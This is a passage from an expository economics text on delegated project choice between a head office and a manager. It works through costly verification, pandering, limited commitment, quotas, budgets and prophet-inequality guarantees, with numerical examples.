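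In general, let $L$ and $H$ be the two ideal budgets in millions, $\ell$ the initial limit, $x$ the budget after an unaudited request and $\pi$ the chance of an audit. Honesty requires $\ell \ge (1-\pi)x$. If an audit costs as much as $C$ budget errors of \$1 million, the smallest loss comes from

$$\ell - L = H - x, \qquad x^2 = H^2 - C.$$

| Cost of an audit | Initial limit | Requests audited | Budget if unaudited | Average loss |
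|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10,000 | \$1.10 million | 78% | \$4.90 million | \$3,900 |
| \$40,000 | \$1.42 million | 69% | \$4.58 million | \$15,000 |
| \$90,000 | \$2.00 million | 50% | \$4.00 million | \$30,000 |
| \$160,000 | \$3.00 million | 0% | \$3.00 million | \$40,000 |

As audits become more expensive, head office lets the manager spend more without an audit. Harris and Raviv (1998), in *Capital Budgeting and Delegation*, reach a similar conclusion about managers who divide capital among several projects. Delegation saves on investigations, so head office delegates more when investigations cost more.

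In Malenko's model, projects keep arriving and head office audits only those above a certain size. An audit costs the same for every project, but the distortion it avoids grows with the investment.

### Rival candidates and a favourite

In the basic problem, one agent knows about all the projects. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, instead study several competing agents. Agent $i$ knows only its own project's value to the principal, $v_i$, and wants the principal to choose that project. The principal can't pay the agents, but it can spend $c_i$ to learn $v_i$ for certain.

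Suppose two managers each want funding for a project, one for the production line and one for the warehouse. The projects' values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and a check costs 0.08. If head office picks a project without asking, it gets 0.5 on average. If it always checks the higher claim and funds that project only if the claim is true, both managers report honestly and head office gets $0.667 - 0.08 = 0.587$ on average.

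Head office can do better by favouring one project, such as the line. It funds the line without a check unless the warehouse's manager claims a value of at least 0.4. In that case, it checks the higher of the two managers' claims. If the claim is true, it funds that project, and otherwise it funds the other. Head office's expected payoff is then 0.608.

Neither manager gains by lying. When the warehouse manager's claim is below 0.4, the line gets funded whatever its manager claims. In every other case, head office checks the higher claim before funding that project, so a manager can't win funding by exaggerating.

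To find the threshold, suppose the warehouse is worth $t$. Head office can take the line unchecked, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[v_1]$ on average, or pay for a check and get the better project. At the best threshold, the two are equally good:

$$\mathbb{E}[v_1] = \mathbb{E}[\max(v_1, t)] - c, \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}[\max(t - v_1,\,0)] = c.$$

The left side of the second equation is head office's average gain from being able to switch to the warehouse. With uniform values it equals $t^2/2$, so $t = \sqrt{2c}$.

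| Cost of a check | Claim that triggers a check | Chance of a check | Payoff with a favourite | Payoff from always checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.559 | 0.487 |
| 0.32 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.517 | 0.347 |

When a check costs 0.18, checking every time is worse than not asking the agent at all, but favouring one project still achieves about a third of the possible gain over a blind choice. When a check costs 0.08, the principal loses 0.059 compared with the first best. Checks account for 0.048 of this loss, and the rest comes from funding the line when the warehouse is better.

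Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no more complicated rule does better. Let $P_i(v_i)$ be manager $i$'s chance of winning with a project worth $v_i$, and let $\varphi_i$ be the lowest such chance at any value. A manager who falsely claims $v_i$ wins only if head office doesn't check. To keep everyone honest, the chance of winning unchecked with a claim of $v_i$ must therefore be no more than $\varphi_i$, so head office has to check with probability $P_i(v_i) - \varphi_i$. Its payoff is then

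$$\sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[P_i(v_i)(v_i - c_i)\big] + \varphi_i c_i \Big).$$

Guaranteeing a manager some chance of winning lets head office check less, but it forces head office to fund some weak projects. For any given threshold, the payoff is linear in the guaranteed chances, so head office loses nothing by giving the whole guarantee to one manager, the favourite.

### Who should be the favourite

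If the managers differ, head office should calculate $t_i - c_i$ for each and favour the one with the highest number. The number is higher for better projects and for projects that cost more to check. For instance, if both values are uniform but checking the line costs 0.08 and checking the warehouse costs 0.02, the numbers are 0.32 and 0.18, so head office should favour the line.

This gives managers a reason to make their projects hard to check, which hurts head office. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a principal may need to modify the rule when agents can influence the cost of checking.

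The favourite isn't necessarily the agent most likely to win. In one of their examples, the favourite's project is worth 1 on average but costs too much to check. The rival's project is uniform between 0.99 and 1.99 and costs almost nothing to check. The rival beats the threshold about 99% of the time, so the favourite wins about 1% of the time.

Fines let head office check less often. Suppose winning is worth 1 to every manager and head office can fine a liar $F$ on top of refusing the project. Wherever the original rule required a check, head office can now check with probability $1/(1+F)$. A fine of 1 has the same effect as halving the cost of a check, and in the example it raises the payoff from 0.608 to 0.634.

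### Checks that come after the choice

A grant agency may learn what a winner is worth only after handing over the money. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) also studies rival candidates, but its principal learns the winner's true value after choosing, at no cost. If the winner lied, the principal can take back only a fraction $\delta$ of what winning was worth to the candidate.

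Under these conditions, the principal can't simply choose the highest claim. A weak candidate has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it would rather claim the maximum and keep part of the prize. Candidates with middling values then have to exaggerate too, until everyone claims the maximum.

To keep candidates honest, the principal has to give even the weakest at least $1-\delta$ times the strongest candidate's chance of winning, where $\delta$ is the share of the prize that a winner loses for lying. With two candidates whose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 1/2$, the best rule sets a bar at 0.586. If only one candidate claims to be above the bar, that candidate wins 85% of the time. Otherwise the principal chooses between them at random. A candidate above the bar therefore wins 71% of the time, and one below it wins 35% of the time. A weak candidate who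 lied would win 71% of the time but keep only half the prize, so lying gains nothing.

The bar $z$ balances the principal's errors on either side of it:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(z - v,\,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\max(v - z,\,0)].$$

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk prove that $z$ is also the most the principal can get, however many candidates there are. With uniform values, $z = 1/(1+\sqrt{1-\delta})$. At $\delta = 1/2$, this is 0.586, which the principal already gets with two candidates. With checks before the choice, at 0.08 each, the payoff instead approaches 0.92 as the number of candidates grows.

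A larger penalty leaves more room for competition. If $\delta = 3/4$ and there are two candidates, the principal should accept claims between 0.44 and 0.78 and choose the highest, breaking ties with a coin toss. Candidates outside this range claim the nearest permitted value. The principal's payoff is then 0.650. A third candidate raises it to 0.667, and further candidates add nothing.

With many candidates, the principal's best rule is to shortlist everyone above the bar and a random share of those below it, then draw the winner by lot. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare this with anecdotes about personnel departments that throw away a random pile of applications. Those departments may be short of time, so the anecdotes are weak support for the model.

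### Costly inspection with one informed agent

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) returns to a single agent who knows every project. The principal could verify the proposed project for free in Armstrong and Vickers's model, but here inspecting project $i$ costs $c_i$. The principal can inspect the agent's proposal, inspect other projects as well, or choose a project without inspecting it. The principal knows how the values $v_i$ are distributed but nothing about the agent's tastes, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues judge each rule by how well it does when the agent's tastes are the worst possible for the principal.

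No rule can guarantee the principal a fixed share of the first best, which is what an informed principal would get on average. Suppose there are ten projects, each worth 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and an inspection costs 10. The first best is 6.51. Inspecting is never worthwhile, because it costs as much as a good project is worth. If the principal is willing to choose some project without inspecting it, an agent who likes that project best can always get it, and the principal expects only 1. With a hundred projects, each worth 100 with probability 1/100, and an inspection cost of 100, the first best rises to 63.4, but the principal can still expect at most 1.

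The best rule is NP-hard to find, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare simple rules with it. A principal who has to search without advice can do very badly. If each of a hundred projects is worth 1 with probability 1/100 and an inspection costs 0.02, searching isn't worth the cost, and the principal gets an average of 0.01 by choosing blindly. If the agent names a good project whenever there is one and the principal inspects only that project, the principal gets at least 0.61 on average. But inspecting every proposal can also be a mistake. If projects are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and an inspection costs 1, a principal who inspects gains nothing, while a blind choice brings an average of 0.5.

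When asking the agent is free, it is enough to choose between two rules:

- Take the project with the highest average value without inspecting it.
- Let the agent propose a project, inspect it, and accept it if $v_i - c_i$ reaches a cutoff.

Let $A$ be the highest average value of any project, and let $B$ be the average of the largest $v_i - c_i$, counting negative numbers as zero. The blind choice yields $A$. With a suitable cutoff, the inspected proposal yields at least $B/2$, by an earlier result of Kleinberg and Kleinberg on free verification.

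No rule can yield more than $A + B$ with the worst-case agent. If the principal has inspected something at least as expensive to inspect as the project $i$ it chooses, its net payoff is at most $v_i - c_i$, so these cases contribute at most $B$. To bound the remaining cases, Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider an agent who prefers projects that are cheap to inspect. The choice in these cases then carries no information about the chosen project's value, so they contribute at most $A$.

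The larger of $A$ and $B/2$ is at least a third of $A + B$, so the principal can always get at least a third of what the best rule would give it. If all inspections cost the same, it can get at least half.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the factor of three is tight, but their example depends on how the principal chooses between the two rules. In their example, two projects are each worth 100 with probability 1% and cost nothing to inspect, while a third is certainly worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The best rule yields about 2.97. A principal who compares the guarantees, $A = 1$ and $B/2 = 0.995$, chooses blind and gets 1. But the inspected proposal would yield 1.99, so a principal who compared the actual payoffs would get two thirds of what the best rule yields.

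The guarantee weakens if consulting the agent costs money. At a cost of a quarter of $B$, it falls from a third to a quarter of the best payoff, and it vanishes as the cost approaches half of $B$. If consulting costs at least $B - I$, where $I$ is the best payoff from inspecting alone, the principal can ignore the agent and still get nearly half of the best payoff. (The theorem is stated for costs above $B - 2I$, but at that level the same argument guarantees only about a third.) The case of intermediate costs remains open.

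### Punishing lies or making them impossible

Unlike evidence, audits leave the manager able to overstate a project's value, and only the fear of punishment prevents it. Correcting the decision doesn't punish the manager. In the running example, the manager gets 0.3 from the line and 0.7 from the warehouse, and head office wants the line. If head office simply builds the line when an audit exposes a lie about the returns, the manager gets the same 0.3 as for an honest report, and so will lie whenever there is any chance of escaping an audit.

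If head office instead funds neither project after a lie, it needs to audit with probability 4/7, or about 57%, since lying then brings the manager $0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.3$. If a liar also loses a bonus worth 3.3, auditing 10% of the time is enough. Head office can get close to the first best at little cost if it can impose a severe penalty, but has to audit often if it has little to take away from the manager.

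An audit can also uncover what the manager would prefer to hide. Under the no-overselling constraint, a good result for the line could never count against the warehouse, but an auditor can look up the line's return without the manager's help. Head office can only audit projects it knows about, though, so an audit wouldn't reveal the cheap lease.

Audits shift the cost of proof to the principal. In the uniform two-project example, free evidence raised the principal's payoff from 0.5 to 0.563. If the principal has to pay 0.08 for an inspection instead, it can keep one project as the default, inspect the other only if the agent asks for it, and fund neither if the inspected project is worth less than 0.58. This gives it a payoff of 0.544. With two rival agents and the same inspection cost, the principal's payoff was 0.608, because each agent argues for a project that a single agent might play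 down.

Evidence has to exist before the manager makes a claim, and an honest manager without documents loses out. Audits avoid this problem but require much more commitment from head office. With two projects, head office had no reason to depart from the evidence cutoff. But after an audit exposes a lie, refusing both projects hurts head office as well as the manager. And if the threat of refusal works, every audit confirms what the manager said, so head office will be tempted to stop paying for audits.

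## Principals who cannot commit, and choices that recur

Many of the rules so far require head office to reject projects it would like to accept once the manager has proposed them. A manager who expects head office to relent can ignore such rules.

### Advice that costs nothing

Problems can arise even when the principal and the agent agree on which project is best. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) assume that each project is worth the same to both, so $u_i = v_i$. The principal can reject every project and take an outside option worth $v_0$, from which the agent gets nothing. The agent can't prove what it knows. Its recommendation is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on payoffs and the principal is free to ignore it.

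In a company version of their example, the production line is worth 1 or 7 and the warehouse 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. If the manager always recommends the better project, a recommended line is worth 7, because a line worth 1 is never better than the warehouse. A recommended warehouse is worth 5 on average. Head office therefore accepts all honest advice if $v_0$ is at most 5.

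Suppose $v_0 = 5.2$. Head office would accept the line if the manager recommended it honestly, but would refuse the warehouse. A manager who expects this always recommends the line, because the manager prefers even a line worth 1 to nothing. The recommendation then carries no information and the line is worth only 4 on average, so head office rejects it too.

Some communication survives if the manager panders, that is, biases the advice towards the project that head office is readier to accept. When the line is worth 1 and the warehouse 4, the manager recommends the line a third of the time. In every other case the manager is honest. Head office always accepts the line and accepts the warehouse a quarter of the time. Neither side can do better:

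- With a warehouse worth 4, the manager expects $4 \times 1/4 = 1$ from recommending it and 1 from recommending the line, and so is willing to do either. A warehouse worth 6 is worth recommending, because it brings 1.5.
- Because the manager recommends the poorer warehouse less often, a recommended warehouse is now worth 5.2 on average. Head office is therefore willing to accept it some of the time.

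For $v_0$ between 5 and 5.5, the manager has to pander with probability $(2v_0 - 10)/(v_0 - 4)$. Above 5.5, the manager would have to recommend poor lines so often that head office would stop accepting the line too, and advice becomes useless.

| Outside option | Chance of pandering when the line is worth 1 and the warehouse 4 | Payoff from advice | Payoff from delegating | Payoff with commitment |
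|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.2 | 33% | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| 5.4 | 57% | 5.57 | 6.00 | 6.15 |
| 5.8 | Head office ignores advice | 5.80 | 6.00 | 6.30 |

The manager panders towards the line even though its average value of 4 is below the warehouse's 5, because the direction of pandering depends on how good a project looks once the manager has ranked it first. The table also shows that a better outside option can hurt head office, because the manager has to distort the advice more to overcome it.

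Head office would do better here by delegating the decision to the manager. When the manager recommends the warehouse, head office is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so it would lose nothing by accepting every recommendation. If it promised to accept them all, the manager would have no reason to pander. Che and colleagues prove that delegation beats advice whenever advice has some influence but involves pandering.

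With full commitment, head office can promise to accept the warehouse a quarter of the time and still get honest advice, since the manager no longer has to pander to keep head office willing to accept. Its payoff is then

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 7 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac14 \cdot 5 + \tfrac34 v_0\right) = 4.125 + 0.375\,v_0.$$

(The article gives 6.6, which is right only when $v_0$ is itself 6.6.)

When values vary continuously, some pandering remains even under the best commitment. Suppose head office starts by accepting everything and then occasionally refuses the warehouse. It gains on average from each refusal, because a recommended warehouse has an expected value below $v_0$. While refusals are rare, the advice changes only when the two projects are almost equally good, so the distortion does almost no harm. Head office can implement the best rule by leaving the decision to an intermediate boss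 who cares about the outside option more than the manager does but less than head office does.

A project can be more likely to win approval when the alternative is better on average. Suppose values follow exponential distributions with an average of 3 for the line and 2 for the warehouse, and $v_0 = 3.4$. Without commitment, head office accepts a recommended warehouse 64% of the time, and the manager recommends it only if it is worth at least 1.56 times as much as the line. If the line's average rises to 4, head office accepts a recommended warehouse 86% of the time, because a warehouse recommended over a better line is probably very good.

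### Holding out for a better list

In the pandering model, the manager speaks once and head office can't check the project's value. In the next two models, head office can verify what the manager proposes, as in Armstrong and Vickers, but the manager can wait and try again.

In *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, Li (2023) models a principal who announces a permission set in each period but can't commit to future sets. The agent either carries out an available project from the current set, which ends the game, or stays silent until the next period.

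Suppose the line is worth 0.9 to the company and 0.3 to the manager, while the warehouse is worth 0.4 to the company and 0.7 to the manager. There is a 60% chance that the manager has both projects, a 20% chance that he has only the line, and a 20% chance that he has only the warehouse. If head office could make a single final offer, it would permit only the line and get $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ on average, compared with 0.50 from permitting both.

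If head office cannot commit, it might permit only the line in the first year. If managers with both projects chose the line, a manager who proposed nothing would have only a warehouse, and head office would permit it in the second year. But then a manager with both would rather wait a year for 0.7 from the warehouse than take 0.3 from the line now. The restriction would only delay the warehouse, so head office should permit both projects at once.

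Li proves that a more sophisticated strategy would not help head office. Suppose head office were certain to give in by some date. The manager would not compromise in the period before, so head office would do better to give in one period earlier. There can therefore be no certain end date, and an initial restriction could lead to a stalemate of any length. During a long stalemate, however, head office learns that the manager is very unlikely to accept anything it is willing to permit. Its expected payoff from holding firm falls towards zero, whereas it could get at least 0.4 by permitting everything, so it would give in. The only equilibrium outcome is full discretion from the start.

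The result requires a patient agent. With projects ranked by the agent's payoff, the agent's discount factor per period must exceed $u_i/u_{i+1}$ for every neighbouring pair. Here that ratio is $0.3/0.7$, or 0.43. A manager who discounts by 10% a year easily meets this condition if head office can revise its list annually. If head office could revise it only every nine years, the manager would take the line immediately. A rigid planning cycle can therefore partly substitute for commitment.

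A head office that can commit to a sequence of permission sets does even better than one that makes a single offer. It permits only the line for nine years, then permits either the line or the warehouse. No manager who has the line available waits that long, and the company still eventually gets the warehouse if that is the only project available. As the company becomes more patient, its payoff approaches the first best of 0.80.

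### Letting the agent make the proposals

Mallick and Teoman (2023), in *The Art of Waiting*, change who moves first. In each period, the agent proposes one of its available projects or stays silent, and the principal accepts or rejects. The principal still can't commit, and it can't carry out a project that the agent hasn't proposed. Even so, the game has an equilibrium in which the principal does as well as it would by committing to the best lottery.

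In the example, the best lottery is the one described earlier, which approves a lone warehouse with probability 3/7. Head office can replace this lottery with delay. Managers who have the line propose it immediately. Those who have only a warehouse stay silent until waiting has reduced it to 3/7 of its original value, which takes about eight years at 10% a year. Head office then accepts it.

If a manager proposes the warehouse too early, head office concludes that the manager also has the line. From then on it rejects the warehouse, because it expects the manager to give up and propose the line next. A manager with both projects therefore gains nothing by proposing the warehouse early.

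| Arrangement | Company's payoff |
|---|---|
| Head office sets a new list each period, no commitment | 0.50 |
| One final permission set | 0.72 |
| Manager proposes, warehouse waits eight years | 0.75 |
| Committed sequence of lists, very patient company | close to 0.80 |

The opposite results depend on what head office can infer from the manager's behaviour. In Li's game, a manager with only a warehouse has to stay silent when head office permits only the line, so head office can't treat silence as misconduct. In Mallick and Teoman's game, no manager is supposed to propose a warehouse early. If one does, the rules of probability don't determine what head office should believe, and the equilibrium assigns head office the most suspicious belief. Head office must also be unable to build the warehouse unasked. Otherwise, it would build the warehouse as soon as the manager's silence convinced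 it that there was no line.

Li's result is also the stronger of the two, because it shows that full discretion is the only equilibrium outcome. Mallick and Teoman show only that a good equilibrium exists, and their game also has a bad one, in which every manager always proposes their favourite, head office gains nothing by rejecting it, and the company gets 0.50. The good equilibrium also relies on head office rejecting every early warehouse, even from a manager who has nothing else and proposed it by mistake. Mallick and Teoman take their result as an argument for inviting proposals from below instead of issuing lists from above. That seems right, but a company would need a way to get its managers to expect the stricter response.

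With more than two projects, they prove the result only under strong assumptions: the two sides rank the projects in opposite orders, the payoffs lie on a straight line, and the possible sets of projects are nested. The result can also hold outside these assumptions, sometimes because the agent can make a proposal that is sure to be rejected. Suppose projects A, B and C are worth 8, 3 and 1 to the principal and 3, 8 and 9 to the agent, who has either A and B, only B, or B and C. An agent with B and C can open by proposing C. The principal will never accept C, but the proposal proves that the agent isn't hiding A, so the principal accepts B in the next period.

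### A quota on reports

A principal who faces many similar choices can limit how often the agent makes a given claim. Suppose a manager recommends what a company should build at $K$ sites. Each site is equally likely to suit a warehouse or a production line, independently of the others, and the company gets 1 from the right building and 0 from the wrong one. The manager gets 0.4 more from a warehouse than from a line at a site that suits a warehouse, and 0.3 more at a site that suits a line. With one site, the manager always recommends a warehouse, and the company gets 0.5 on average.

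With two sites, head office can require the manager to recommend exactly one warehouse. If only one site suits a warehouse, the manager puts it there, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. If both sites are of the same kind, which happens half the time, the quota forces one mistake. The company therefore gets 0.75 per site.

With $K$ sites and a quota of $K/2$ warehouses, let $X$ be the number of suitable sites. A manager who is as honest as the quota allows makes $|X - K/2|$ mistakes. The typical gap between $X$ and its average grows only with the square root of $K$, so the share of mistakes shrinks:

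$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|X - K/2|}{K} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi K}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt K}.$$

| Sites | Share of mistakes | Company's payoff per site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.750 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.877 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.987 |

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proves a general version for groups whose members each have private preferences. Everyone reports their preferences on every decision, but each person's reports must match the known frequencies of those preferences. In one example, two people vote on a series of yes-or-no questions, and each may care a little or a lot. A single vote can't reveal who cares more when they disagree, because both would claim to care a lot. With two questions, each can say which one matters more to them.

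The theorem holds for any target rule that is efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise someone's expected payoff without lowering another's. If a person could gain by swapping their reports on two decisions, a rule that made the swap for them would help them and leave everyone else's expected payoff unchanged, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

This argument assumes that each person's payoff depends only on their own information. In project choice, the company's payoff depends on what the manager knows, so the manager's swaps can hurt it. If the manager enjoyed warehouses more at unsuitable sites, the manager would build them there under the same quota, and with 100 sites the company would get the right building only 4% of the time. The manager can want too many warehouses overall, but a quota works only if the manager and head office agree on which sites should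 get them first.

Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in a comment on the article, correct its definition of being as truthful as possible. The original bound on the number of false reports was too tight, but the share of false reports still falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism for bargaining between a buyer and a seller that uses slightly richer reports and makes the remaining loss shrink exponentially.

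If the sites come up one at a time, the quota causes no more mistakes than before, as long as the manager is patient. With two sites, a manager who finds the first unsuitable can gain 0.3 by building a warehouse there anyway, or save the warehouse for the second site, where it is worth 0.35 to him on average. A manager who discounts the second decision by more than about 14% builds at the first site. Quotas that run for many years therefore give managers a reason to use up their favourite option early.

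Head office also has to know the right quota. If 70% of sites suit a warehouse but head office allows warehouses at only 50%, about a fifth of the decisions will be wrong, no matter how many are made.

### A budget when the bias is unknown

*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies a principal who doesn't know how the agent's preferences differ from its own and wants the rule that does best against the worst possible agent. The best rules lead every type of agent to behave as if it shared the principal's preferences. If the principal knows only that both sides want higher actions in better cases, it should ask the agent only for a ranking. For example, a school can require that the top 10% of students get an A and let the teacher decide which students those are.

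If the manager wants to spend more, or less, than head office does on every project by the same unknown amount $b$, fixing the total is enough to keep $b$ from affecting how the manager divides the money. Let $\theta_i$ be head office's ideal spending on project $i$, so that the manager's ideal is $\theta_i + b$, and let each side's loss on a project be the square of the gap between actual and ideal spending. With a fixed total across $N$ projects, the manager does best by making this gap the same on every project. Head office would also want equal gaps, so both would choose the same division whatever $b$ is.

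Return to the earlier spending problem, where the ideal amount was uniform between 0 and \$1 million. If the budget averages half a million per project, every project's error equals the gap between half a million and the average ideal amount, and the expected loss per project is

$$\frac{1}{12N}.$$

With ten projects, the typical error is about \$91,000, slightly less than the \$93,000 from the best ceiling for a manager known to want \$100,000 too much. The budget also works for any value of $b$. With 100 projects, the typical error falls to \$29,000.

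A budget fails if the manager prefers extremes, because a few overfunded projects and many underfunded ones can still add up to the budgeted total. Frankel's 2011 draft proposes fixing the variance of the amounts as well as their sum when the agent may favour extreme or moderate choices.

### Future discretion as a reward

In a continuing relationship, head office can reward the manager with freedom to choose. Suppose the manager has a new warehouse to propose every year and, half the time, a line as well, with the usual payoffs. Head office lets the manager choose freely at first. Each time the manager chooses a warehouse, head office accepts only lines for the next four years, then restores the manager's freedom.

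A manager who proposes the line gives up 0.4 this year but keeps their discretion. If the manager discounts by 10% a year, this discretion is worth just over 0.42, so the manager does better by proposing the line whenever there is one. Three years of restrictions would be too short, because the manager would lose only 0.38.

Head office has to refuse decent warehouses during the four years, but it can't commit to doing so. It refuses because, if it ever gave in, the manager would expect it to do so again and would propose only warehouses, worth 0.4 a year. At the same discount rate, giving in is worth 4.0 to the company in total, and refusing is worth about 4.6. The arrangement gives the company the equivalent of 0.53 a year, compared with 0.40 if the manager always chose freely and 0.65 with full information. Some of the shortfall from the full-information figure is unavoidable, because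 head office can't tell a manager who hid a line from one who had none and must restrict both.

In Li, Matouschek and Powell's *Power Dynamics in Organizations* (2017), the agent earns future discretion by proposing the principal's preferred project. Martellini and Menzio's *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination* (2023) considers a firm that repeatedly chooses among applicants and is biased against one group. A regulator can reward the firm for hiring from that group by lowering its chance of losing the right to make its own hiring decisions.

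### Learning which projects exist

A head office that is new to a type of decision doesn't know which projects its managers usually have, so it can't calculate a quota or a cutoff. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice*, let such a principal learn over $T$ rounds. The principal commits to a way of adjusting its permission set after each proposal. They measure its success by total regret, the shortfall from what it would have earned by using the best permission set from the start.

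If the same projects are available in every round and the agent thinks only about the current one, learning is easy. Head office accepts anything at first and sees the warehouse, worth 0.4. It then demands more than 0.4 and sees the line, worth 0.9. When it demands more than 0.9, it gets nothing, so it returns to a cutoff of 0.9 for good. Total regret is $0.5 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.4$, however long the relationship lasts.

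A manager who looks ahead would hide the line in the second round, so that head office concludes there is only a warehouse. If the manager cares equally about all rounds, no learning rule can prevent this. Any rule that does well when there is only a warehouse must accept it in almost every round. A manager who also has the line can therefore keep hiding it and get nearly 0.7 per round instead of 0.3. The hold-out resembles the one in Li's model, but here it succeeds even though head office can commit, because there is no limit on how long the manager will hold out.

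If the manager discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per round, head office can make hiding unprofitable by reacting slowly. Suppose it waits $D$ rounds before acting on anything it learns. Hiding a project costs the manager at least $\varepsilon$ now, where $\varepsilon$ is the least that any project gives the manager, and can't bring any benefit until $D$ rounds later. A delay of

$$D = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

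rounds is long enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is about 35 rounds. The total regret then stays bounded as $T$ grows. But if the principal's best project is worth almost nothing to the agent, the necessary delay can exceed the whole relationship, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

When the projects' values change randomly from round to round, head office has to estimate how well each cutoff performs on average. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that total regret can then be kept to the order of $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so regret per decision still shrinks towards zero. They assume that projects of similar value to the agent are also of similar value to the principal. A client who hires repeatedly through an online labour platform such as Upwork, one of their examples, might get through 35 rounds in a few months, but a company that chooses one building a year would wait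 decades before using what it had learned.

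## How much of the full-information payoff can be guaranteed

The exact losses worked out so far each hold for one particular distribution. A head office may also want to know the worst it could do under any distribution of returns and any preferences its manager might have. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, show that the office can always secure at least half of the first best with a single cutoff.

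Their main model is close to Armstrong and Vickers's, in which the principal can verify the project the agent proposes. Here the agent has $n$ projects with independent values $v_i$, and the principal knows the distribution of each value but needs no information about the agent's payoffs.

### The gambler and the prophet

The proof relies on the prophet inequality, a result from probability theory. A gambler watches independent, non-negative random numbers appear one at a time. The gambler knows each number's distribution and must either take the current number and stop or let it go for good. A prophet who sees all the numbers in advance takes the largest. *Matroid Prophet Inequalities* (Kleinberg and Weinberg, 2012) recounts that Krengel, Sucheston and Garling proved the gambler can get at least half as much as the prophet on average. Samuel-Cahn later showed that the gambler can do this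 by taking the first number that reaches a fixed cutoff.

If head office accepts any project worth at least $c$, the manager proposes the one he or she likes most among those that qualify. Head office therefore gets what a gambler with the same cutoff would get if the values appeared in order of the manager's preference, starting with the favorite. This order may depend on the values themselves, for instance if the manager dislikes whatever is good for the company, so the proof has to work for every order.

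Let $M = \mathbb{E}[\max_i v_i]$ be the first best, set the cutoff at $c = M/2$, and let $p$ be the probability that at least one project passes.

- Whenever some project passes, head office gets at least $c$. This contributes $pc$.
- If project $i$ is the only one that passes, the manager has to propose it, and head office gets an extra $v_i - c$. All the other projects fail with probability at least $1-p$, whatever $v_i$ is. The extras therefore add at least $(1-p)\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\max(v_i - c, 0)]$.

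The sum of these excesses is at least the best project's excess over $c$, which averages at least $M - c$. Head office's payoff is therefore at least

$$pc + (1-p)(M-c) = \frac{M}{2}.$$

Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a different cutoff, the median of the best project's value, which gives the same guarantee.

With two projects whose values are uniform on $[0,1]$, the first best is 2/3 and the cutoff is 1/3. If the manager's tastes are unrelated to the returns, the company gets 0.593, or 89% of the first best. If the manager always prefers the project that is worse for the company, it still gets 0.543, or 81%. With the median cutoff, 0.707, the company gets 64% of the first best in the first case and 63% in the second.

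### Why the guarantee stops at half

Suppose the warehouse is always worth 1 to the company, while the production line is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The manager gets 1 from the warehouse and almost nothing from the line. An informed head office would build the line when it is worth 100 and the warehouse otherwise, for an average of $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$. If head office permits the warehouse, the manager always proposes it and the company gets 1. If head office refuses the warehouse, the company gets 100 with probability 1%, which also averages 1.

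Lotteries don't help here. If head office sometimes approves the warehouse when the manager proposes it alone, it must choose the warehouse just as often when both projects are available, or the manager won't reveal a valuable line. The gain in the first case and the loss in the second cancel. A lottery would help if the manager got something from the line. If that payoff were 0.3, head office could approve the warehouse 30% of the time and get 1.297, or 65% of the first best.

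The guarantee is no better when all projects come from the same distribution. Suppose there are 100 projects, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100 to the company and almost nothing to the manager. Otherwise, it is worth 1 to both. The first best is 1.985, but head office gets 1 by permitting every project and 0.995 by permitting only the rare kind.

### When the agent's tastes are unrelated to value

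The guarantee rises to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, if the projects come from the same continuous distribution and each project's value to the agent is independent of its value to the principal. Hajiaghayi and Shin mention only the condition on the distribution, but the last example shows that that condition isn't enough by itself.

To prove the result, set the cutoff so that each of the $n$ projects passes with probability $1/n$. The average value of a passing project is then

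$$c + n\,\mathbb{E}[\max(v - c, 0)],$$

which is at least $M$, because the best of $n$ projects can't exceed $c$ by more than all their excesses combined. Since the agent's tastes are unrelated to value, its proposal is as good on average as any passing project. At least one project passes with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, so the principal gets at least that share of the first best. The share is 75% for two projects and 65% for ten, and it never falls below $1 - 1/e$.

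If the principal can also observe how much the agent would enjoy the proposed project, the guarantee approaches 74.5% of the full-information payoff as the number of projects grows. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's rule sets a higher minimum value for projects that the agent likes more. These projects correspond to the early numbers in the gambler's problem, when the gambler should be choosier because many numbers are still to come. Armstrong and Vickers's threshold $r(u)$ also rises with $u$ when the principal cares only about $v$.

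### What half of the first best means

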